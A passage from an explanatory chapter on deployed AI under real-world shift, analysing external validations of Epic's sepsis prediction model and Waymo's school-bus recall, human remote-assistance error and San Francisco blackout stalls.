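The model's AUROC at Michigan was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Results elsewhere were similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model's first version at 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single study, where AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of admissions, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the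 highest AUROCs.

### The argument over what counts as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently, which explains part of the gap between their figures. In Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's medical centre, Karandeep Singh of the Michigan team explained that Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which require physical signs such as failing organs.

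Epic disputed the study's findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, but he objected that hospitals bill differently and clinicians miss cases, so a model trained on labels that depend on billing and diagnosis learns to predict only the sepsis that clinicians recognise, and only when they recognise it. Those labels leave out the missed cases, in which an alarm would help most.

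A later study shows how much the definition alone can matter. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing staff the scores. They then compared scores from 198,494 hospital visits with three standard definitions:

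| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare quality reporting (SEP-1) | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Clinical research (Sepsis-3) | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| CDC surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

All three rows use the same patients and model, but not all use the same alert threshold. The Medicare definition gave the best AUROC, yet only 6.8% of alarms were correct under it, partly because it counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3. A hospital comparing two vendors by AUROC therefore needs to know which definition each one used.

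### Signs that doctors already suspected sepsis

A sepsis alarm is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. Doctors who suspect it usually order a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and these orders go into the records the model uses. Kamran and colleagues found that in 85% of cases, such orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

They tested the first version on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations and varied which scores counted. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, about the same as chance, when they also removed scores from after the first order that suggested treatment. Sensitivity across the same three tests fell from 79% to 38% and then to 20%.

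Some of that decline is expected, because less information is available early in a stay. To allow for this, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, co-author Jenna Wiens suggests that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". An antibiotic order is a shortcut like those that misled the image classifiers, except that it still works in a new hospital. It predicts sepsis well wherever doctors are alert, but the prediction reflects what they already suspect.

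The timing was no better at two county emergency departments in Houston, where *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits from 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes, and about half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after sepsis began. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases had an alert in the six hours before onset.

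### The first weeks of COVID-19

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within a few weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared a week shortly before the first COVID-19 case in each health system with a week shortly after. The average number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

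Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many healthier patients were missing. If none of those patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining patients would still have produced 953 alerts a day, and the share would have risen to 14% (953 / 6,634). The rest of the rise must reflect sicker patients or patients with a new disease.

Several shifts happened at once. The mix of patients changed, sepsis may have become more common, and a viral infection could produce the same readings as a bacterial one but need different treatment. The study did not check whether the alerts were correct, so it can't show that the model's accuracy fell. But even correct alerts burden an understaffed ward. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported getting too many.

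### A second version, tuned at each site

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which are many short sequences of yes-or-no questions, each fitted to correct the errors left by the ones before. A health system can also retrain it on data from its own past patients, a process called local tuning. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

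These counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026). The team followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned version 2 before switching it on. At each site, they looked for the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
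|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four sites, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also relied less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician first showed signs of recognising sepsis, AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they stopped counting scores at the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but stopping at the first lactate test reduced AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

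The practical difficulty is setting the alarm threshold. At Michigan, 60% of patients with sepsis reached a score of 14, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there. Michigan's threshold would have caught more cases at Emory but raised more false alarms. A score of 37 does not mean a 37% risk, and the same score may correspond to different risks at different hospitals. Tuning adds to the difficulty because the four sites were in effect running four different models under one name.

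The best threshold can also differ within a single organisation. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity under Sepsis-3 was 9 for all visits and 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital therefore has to choose its threshold using data from its own patients, and probably has to check it again after each retraining.

The differences in AUROC also reflect differences between the hospitals' patients. Sepsis that begins outside hospital appears to be easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay, and Emory and MetroHealth had more of the easier kind. They also saw many people with minor problems, who are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. Including such people can raise the AUROC substantially. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the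 emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits in their data were by people who went home from there.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded from the calculation patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of all cases.

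It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from local tuning. Version 2 also differs from version 1 in its method and training labels, and all four sites tuned the model, so the study had no untuned copy for comparison.

### The same alarm where sepsis is rarer

Oregon's alarm makes a convenient example of label shift, a change in how common the outcome is. Its sensitivity was 60% and its specificity 88%, and 6.4% of visits involved sepsis. Suppose a hospital with a prevalence of 1.8%, like MetroHealth's, installed exactly this alarm, and that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. For every 10,000 visits:

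| | 6.4% have sepsis | 1.8% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 640 | 180 |
| Correct alarms (60% of cases) | 384 | 108 |
| Visits without sepsis | 9,360 | 9,820 |
| False alarms (12% of these) | 1,123 | 1,178 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 25% | 8% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because most patients don't have sepsis in either hospital, but the second hospital has fewer cases to find. Staff at the first hospital would check about four patients for each case they find, and staff at the second about twelve, even though sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are identical.

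The general formula, with π for prevalence, is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

A hospital that knows its sepsis prevalence can use this to estimate its workload before installing the alarm. To keep a quarter of alerts correct at 1.8% prevalence without missing more cases, the alarm would need a specificity of about 97%.

MetroHealth's actual figure was 20%, far better than the 8% in the example. Its specificity was 96%, so patients without sepsis must have been easier to distinguish from those with it there than in Oregon. If the hospitals had used the same model and differed only by label shift, patients with sepsis would have had the same spread of scores everywhere, and a single threshold would have caught 60% of them in each hospital. The actual thresholds ranged from 14 to 37, so more than prevalence had changed. The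 formula gives a useful first estimate but can't replace a local test.

### One score per stay or one every hour

A patient scored every 15 minutes for six days receives nearly 600 scores. Most studies reduce these to one, usually the highest, and ask whether it was higher for patients who developed sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared this practice with evaluating each prediction as it arrives. The study used an untuned copy of version 2, which ran silently during 31,951 hospitalisations in three Boston-area hospitals.

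The AUROC was 0.86 with one score per stay. The team then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC by this method was 0.62. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, there were 6 false alarms for every correct one when counted per stay, and 24 when counted per prediction.

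The per-stay method favours the model. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it excludes any false alarms earlier in the stay. Ward staff could not choose that window because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays, with a median of under five hours compared with almost seven days for the others, which left little time for a false alarm.

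Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which muted the alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. Wong and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the proportion of correct ones stayed low.

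When researchers scored each prediction, tuned copies did better. Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. This may be evidence that tuning helps, but Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so differences in method could explain part of the gap. None of the three studies compared tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

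Counting per stay makes sense if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, and Wong and colleagues' figures imply four to eight alerts per case on that count. If a nurse has to act on each alert immediately, the relevant figure is the number of alerts per case in the next few hours, which was 21 to 35 for a 12-hour window.

### Duke's model in Ohio

A model can also perform well at new hospitals without retraining. Duke University trained Sepsis Watch, a neural network, on 2014 and 2015 records from its own hospital in North Carolina, and has used it in patient care since 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Summa's hospitals differ in kind from Duke's,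 and the visits took place in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

This is good evidence against the view that every hospital model fails outside the hospital where it was developed. But the results are less comparable with those for Epic's model than they appear. The test covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where Epic's version 2 also does best, with an AUROC of 0.90 at Mass General Brigham. It also used yet another definition of sepsis. Duke's own researchers led the test and used past records, so no clinician acted on the scores.

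An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also reports the share of alarms that were correct. At 60% sensitivity, it was 16% to 24%, in the same range as for Epic's tuned model. The department with the highest AUROC, 0.960, had the lowest share of correct alarms. The threshold again strongly affected the workload. At the largest department, raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 on the model's scale reduced alerts from 147 a day to 29. The model still caught 84% of cases, but the average warning time fell from 7.1 hours to 4.2.

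### How an alarm changes the data used to judge it

Once staff can see the alerts, they act on them, and their actions enter the records that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis. This can distort the results in either direction.

Suppose an alarm goes off for 100 patients, of whom 25 would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. Doctors treat some of them early, and 10 of the 25 recover before they meet the criteria for sepsis. The records show only 15 cases, so the share of correct alarms appears to be 15% instead of 25%, even though the alarm helped 10 people. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that this bias grows as a model improves outcomes more.

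The definition of sepsis can cause the opposite error. Sepsis-3, as hospitals compute it from records, requires a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ trouble. Suppose the alarm instead prompts doctors to order both for 10 patients whose organs are failing for another reason. Those patients would then count as sepsis cases, and the share of correct alarms would appear to be 35%. In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues noted that the orders an alert prompts may also raise the model's later scores.

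In the terms used for the bakery, this is concept shift caused by the system itself. The same vital signs now lead to a different outcome because an alarm prompts treatment. This also complicates retraining, since a model trained on patients whom its own alarms helped to save may learn to treat their symptoms as harmless. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes such feedback loops as an unsolved problem for updating the Sepsis Watch model.

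Accuracy after installation is therefore an ambiguous guide to whether a model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients and keep a good AUROC. If doctors withheld treatment from people with a poor forecast, for instance, more of those people would die and the forecast would look accurate. The paper also argues that a useful model's AUROC may fall, and suggests that this could change how the 2021 Michigan result is interpreted. Such a fall seems unlikely to be the main explanation for that result because, according to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 study left out hospitalisations that were eligible for alerts, so the alarm had little chance to change outcomes for the patients who were included.

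A silent trial, like those in Boston, avoids the problem because staff do not yet see the alerts. Once they do, a hospital could withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, but that becomes hard to defend when staff depend on them. Wong and colleagues could not run version 2 silently because the four health systems relied on sepsis alerts for care. They instead compared the recorded rate of sepsis before and after the switch and found no change. This is reassuring, though the two errors could in principle cancel out. The sites had also used version 1's alerts before the switch, so the effect was present in the earlier records too.

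### What advice-only protects against and what false alarms cost

In the hospitals studied, the model can raise an alert but, unlike some newer medical AI, cannot order a drug. In the 2021 Michigan data, 6,128 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert did not involve sepsis. If the software had started antibiotics automatically, all of those patients would have received treatment for a condition they did not have. When a clinician reviews a false alert first and recognises it as false, the clinician loses a few minutes.

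This protection depends on the clinician having time to look and not developing *alert fatigue*, the tendency to ignore warnings after too many false ones. Kamran and colleagues add that false alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and draw staff away from patients who do have sepsis. They cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% of alarms should be correct to reasonably balance fatigue against benefit. At Mass General Brigham, no more than 50% of version 2's alarms were correct at any threshold.

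Even a correct alarm may add nothing if clinicians are already treating the patient. In the 2021 Michigan study, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Restricting the model to advice does not help the patients it misses, of whom there were 1,709 in the Michigan data. The danger increases if staff begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe.

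Alarms may still be worth keeping. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so a few hours' warning could matter a great deal. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies of many kinds of alert and found them associated with a 19% lower risk of death. One before-and-after study of Epic's model reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital.

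Dutta and colleagues warn that the second result may partly reflect better detection of mild cases. If 14 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 14%. If staff then also record 20 patients with milder cases, all of whom survive, the rate drops to 11.7% (14 of 120), though no additional lives were saved. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which Epic's model did not speed up antibiotic treatment. Wong and colleagues found that version 2 ranks patients better than version 1 did, but they did not set out to measure deaths, so their study does not show whether more patients survive.

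## Robotaxis, school buses and a city blackout

Unlike a sepsis alarm, which leaves the decision to a doctor or nurse, a robotaxi acts on its own decisions, usually with nobody on board who could correct them. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, had 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they drove over four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides each week. Regulators demanded explanations for two of the fleet's failures, so the public record on both is unusually detailed. In the autumn of 2025, cars correctly stopped for school buses but then drove on while the buses were still signalling. In December, during a power cut in San Francisco, cars stood still when they should have kept driving.

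Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 system does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, but it works only inside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for. Waymo intends its cars to handle school buses and broken traffic lights, so both are within that domain.

### Cars that stopped for a bus and drove on

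American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign on a hinged arm while children get on or off, and drivers must wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus and halted. It then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, but the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged earlier cases likely.

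Waymo gave the explanation in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Its software includes features that keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The software also predicts what other road users are about to do. On 20 August Waymo released a version that made these predictions differently, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September.

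From then on, a car could slow or stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and then drive past the stop arm. This could happen if the software calculated from the new predictions that the yielding car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and so ranked getting out of the way above staying put. The features for making way were older than the August release, but they had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo did not describe the mistaken predictions, but one plausible example is that the bus was about to pull away.

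Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that making way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with active signals. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The recall report does not support blaming a gap in the training data. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, and its description of the defect does not mention training data. The cars had usually noticed the bus, since they slowed or stopped for it. In the terms used for the bakery, this looks like an unmodelled nuance in the goal rather than in the inputs, much like the robot that was rewarded for moving a box but not for avoiding the vase. More pictures of school buses would probably not have fixed it, because the repair changed how the software ranked two aims.

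### How a test can miss a rare combination

The trouble came from combining two features in a situation that is a small part of driving. Making way for a bus is sensible, and a new prediction method may well be better in ordinary traffic. Testing every combination of such features is rarely practical, because a system with 50 of them has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and each would need testing in many kinds of traffic.

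Even a test aimed at school buses can miss a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose a new release wrongly passes one in every 1,000 stopped buses. A test with 200 stopped buses would show no failure 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 buses. A fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses a week would commit about ten violations in its first week.

A long driving record is weaker evidence here than it appears. Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, all of them before the August release. One software version's record is evidence about the next version only to the extent that the two behave alike. Similarly, the held-out score of one copy of an image classifier did little to predict how another copy would do on pixelated pictures.

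### The school district asks for a pause

On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD, the school district of Austin, Texas, sent Waymo a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*. The district had recorded Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

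The district argued that the software update was clearly not working, because five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weaker evidence than later incidents, because the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software. By mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, School Transportation News reported, and the district repeated its request.

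The request amounted to narrowing the operational design domain by time of day. Such a limit works even if nobody has found the fault. But the two windows add up to more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours. Some riders would have travelled instead in human-driven cars, which by Waymo's figures injure pedestrians far more often.

Waymo did not make that argument publicly, as far as the press accounts show. On 24 November, NHTSA asked the company whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district later said that Waymo had refused to stop operating near schools, and CBT News noted that the company's statement gave no reason. Waymo told The Independent that it had met the district, worked with it to collect data on light patterns and conditions, and seen "material improvement" in its performance.

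A few months later, Waymo did restrict where its cars could drive because of another fault. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to handle such closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

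That fault resembles the one at the school buses. Waymo attributed the freeway fault to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A freeway ban is also easier for the company to accept than a ban on rush-hour driving, since many trips can use other streets, though they take longer.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

When a Waymo car's software has low confidence in how to proceed, it can request advice from a human agent. This is a form of abstention, which Waymo calls remote assistance. Agents answer specific requests, and the software can use or reject their advice. They do not steer the cars or monitor particular ones. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars.

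*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which this safeguard failed. The board has not yet determined the cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear. A Waymo car coming the other way with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop.

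The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and there were no crashes.

In this incident the car waited and requested help, and the person gave the wrong answer, so the recalled fault does not explain it. It also happened during the morning window that the district had asked Waymo to avoid. Avoiding that window would have prevented the incident, although the district had made the request in response to a different fault.

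Seven companies told a Senate inquiry that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The office also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had played a part. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the Waymo agents without US licences work overseas, and a typical signal between a car and a US centre takes about 150 milliseconds, which matters little to a stationary car.

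The promise to reject bad advice has a more basic weakness. A car asks because it is unsure, so it often has little ground for overruling the answer. It could still give the answer less than full weight. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 90% before it asks, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 16%.

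Waiting for a school bus usually takes a minute or so, and driving on could kill a child, so a 16% chance is enough reason to keep waiting or to ask a second person. A car that had started at 50% would be down to 2% after the same answer. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that how far a human answer shifts the car's estimate should depend on how reliable such answers are.

### Incidents after the fix

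On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether an earlier repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

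The two statements are compatible, and neither shows whether the repair worked. The faulty release was widely in use for about two months before the update was complete, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. Most incidents could therefore fall in the later period even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply. Some may have had other causes, such as the wrong answer from Michigan.

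Austin's figures suggest that the rate did drop. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations, or 1.5 a week. It counted five more in the next eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week, although those weeks included the winter holidays. The district knew of 16 violations on 18 November, the day after the update was complete, so most of the 24 it had reported by January happened before or during the repair. If NHTSA's count includes these, the majority in that count must come largely from other places or from later months.

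Waymo's reply also has limits. A violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and an authority acts on it, so illegal passes can occur without any citations. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. California drivers have to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo designs its cars to do the same. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

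Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to go, and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, some signals were out from noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., roughly sunset in San Francisco in late December, requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. The company did not link the surge to sunset. It suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

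Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The total of 1,593 overstates the trouble at dark signals because it includes stops in ordinary congestion. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

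The harm to other people was still serious. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

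Before Waymo explained what had happened, several specialists suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, as saying, "This is not an edge case. California loses power all the time." Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

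Waymo's later account largely supports Koopman. The blackout was a covariate shift, in the sense used earlier, because dark signals became far more common while the right way to cross one stayed the same. Waymo says the cars recognised most of the dark signals and handled them correctly. The procedure for the remaining, doubtful cases broke down.

### When every car asks at once

The size of review team needed depends on how many requests arrive at once, as well as how many arrive in a day. Every company in the Senate inquiry refused to disclose how often its vehicles send requests for help, so the following calculation is an illustration. The 3,000 cars and 70 agents are Waymo's figures for February 2026, and the other numbers are invented.

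Suppose each car asks for help once every 100 minutes, and each answer takes an agent one minute. The fleet then sends 30 requests a minute, which keep 30 agents busy on average. If the cars ask independently, the number of agents needed at any moment has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. A team of 70 is more than seven standard deviations above the average, so a car almost never has to wait for an agent. From these figures, a manager might reasonably think the team is too large.

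Now put 800 of the cars in a blackout, where each one asks after every eight minutes of driving. The other 2,200 still send 22 requests a minute. If agents answer those first, 48 agents remain for the 800 cars, which would send 100 requests a minute if none of them had to wait. A queue forms. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the cars that are still moving send only 48 requests a minute:

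| | Ordinary day, all cars | Blackout, 800 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Agents available | 70 | 48 |
| Requests a minute if nobody waits | 30 | 100 |
| Cars moving | nearly all | 48 × 8 = 384 |
| Cars standing still | about 30 | 800 − 384 = 416 |
| Time from request to answer | 1 minute | 416 / 48 = 8.7 minutes |

More than half of the cars in the blackout area would be stopped at any moment, even though the team was more than twice as large as an ordinary day required. That spare capacity was calculated for independent requests, but a power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help for the same reason. People who approve the actions of software agents can face a similar backlog.

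The real situation can be worse than this because a car waiting at a junction blocks the cars behind it, including other robotaxis. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed to pictures of this happening and suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could lengthen delays beyond what a shortage of staff alone would cause. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may clear a car to move while another car is still blocking it.

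In the example, keeping up would take about 111 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring more agents. If each car sent a request after every 16 minutes of driving instead of every eight, the 800 cars would send about 47 a minute, and the 48 agents could just keep up.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which a car at a single dark signal cannot easily tell from a broken lamp. This gives each car an input it lacked, as the market calendar did for the bakery, and lowers the number of requests. Waymo also added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests, so that staff can respond sooner. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say when the company would expand its capacity to respond.

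### When stopping is the hazard

An automated car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a state in which the danger of a crash is acceptably low. Several companies told the Senate inquiry that their vehicles do this if they cannot reach a remote agent in time, typically by pulling over. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the trucking company Aurora, gives the example of pulling safely off the freeway. A robotaxi's fallback usually ends with the car stopped, whereas a data centre can hand its cooling over to a simpler controller that keeps the plant running.

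Smith has argued for four years that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. If a car waiting for help pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably class its system as Level 3, which means it may depend on a person to take over. By that reading, some of the cars in San Francisco were less independent than their label implied.

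Stopping is a good fallback when a single car has a fault, such as a failed sensor, because traffic can go round it until a crew collects it. It works badly when hundreds of cars stop at once, because together they can close a junction, or when a stopped car blocks someone with an urgent need. A stopped car cannot run anyone over, but the patient in the delayed ambulance faced a risk that the car's sensors would not have registered.

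The two Waymo cases also show that no single default is safe in both situations. A rule such as "if nobody answers within a minute, proceed with care" would have cleared many junctions in San Francisco, but in Austin it could have sent the car past the school bus's stop arm even without a human error. Waiting indefinitely for an answer would have suited the bus but left the junctions blocked. The fallback therefore has to depend on why the car is unsure, and the car must identify that reason correctly.

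Outside help alone is not enough in an emergency. An earthquake could cut power, mobile networks and roads at once, and the crews who retrieve stranded cars would be stuck in the same traffic. Smith and a colleague called for emergency plans that assume lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Koopman later suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Unlike a test of one car's driving, such drills test the fleet, the agents and the hotline together.

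### Twelve times fewer injuries and a repeated fault

In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo answers criticism over the school buses by stating that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The figure is Waymo's own, and it depends on a comparison with human driving on similar roads. But even if the true human rate were half of what Waymo assumed, its cars would still have one-sixth as many such crashes as human drivers.

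Human drivers also set a poor example at school buses. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, three of them while the Waymo car was waiting and before it had sent its question. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses.

Self-driving cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still do worse in one situation. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would injure 120 pedestrians and Waymo's cars injure 10. Suppose also that the cars illegally pass 100 stopped school buses over that distance, where human drivers would have passed 20, and that one such pass in 1,000 injures a child. The illegal passes then account for 0.1 of the cars' 10 injuries. Fixing the fault would hardly change the overall injury rate, even though the cars illegally pass school buses five times as often as human drivers would.

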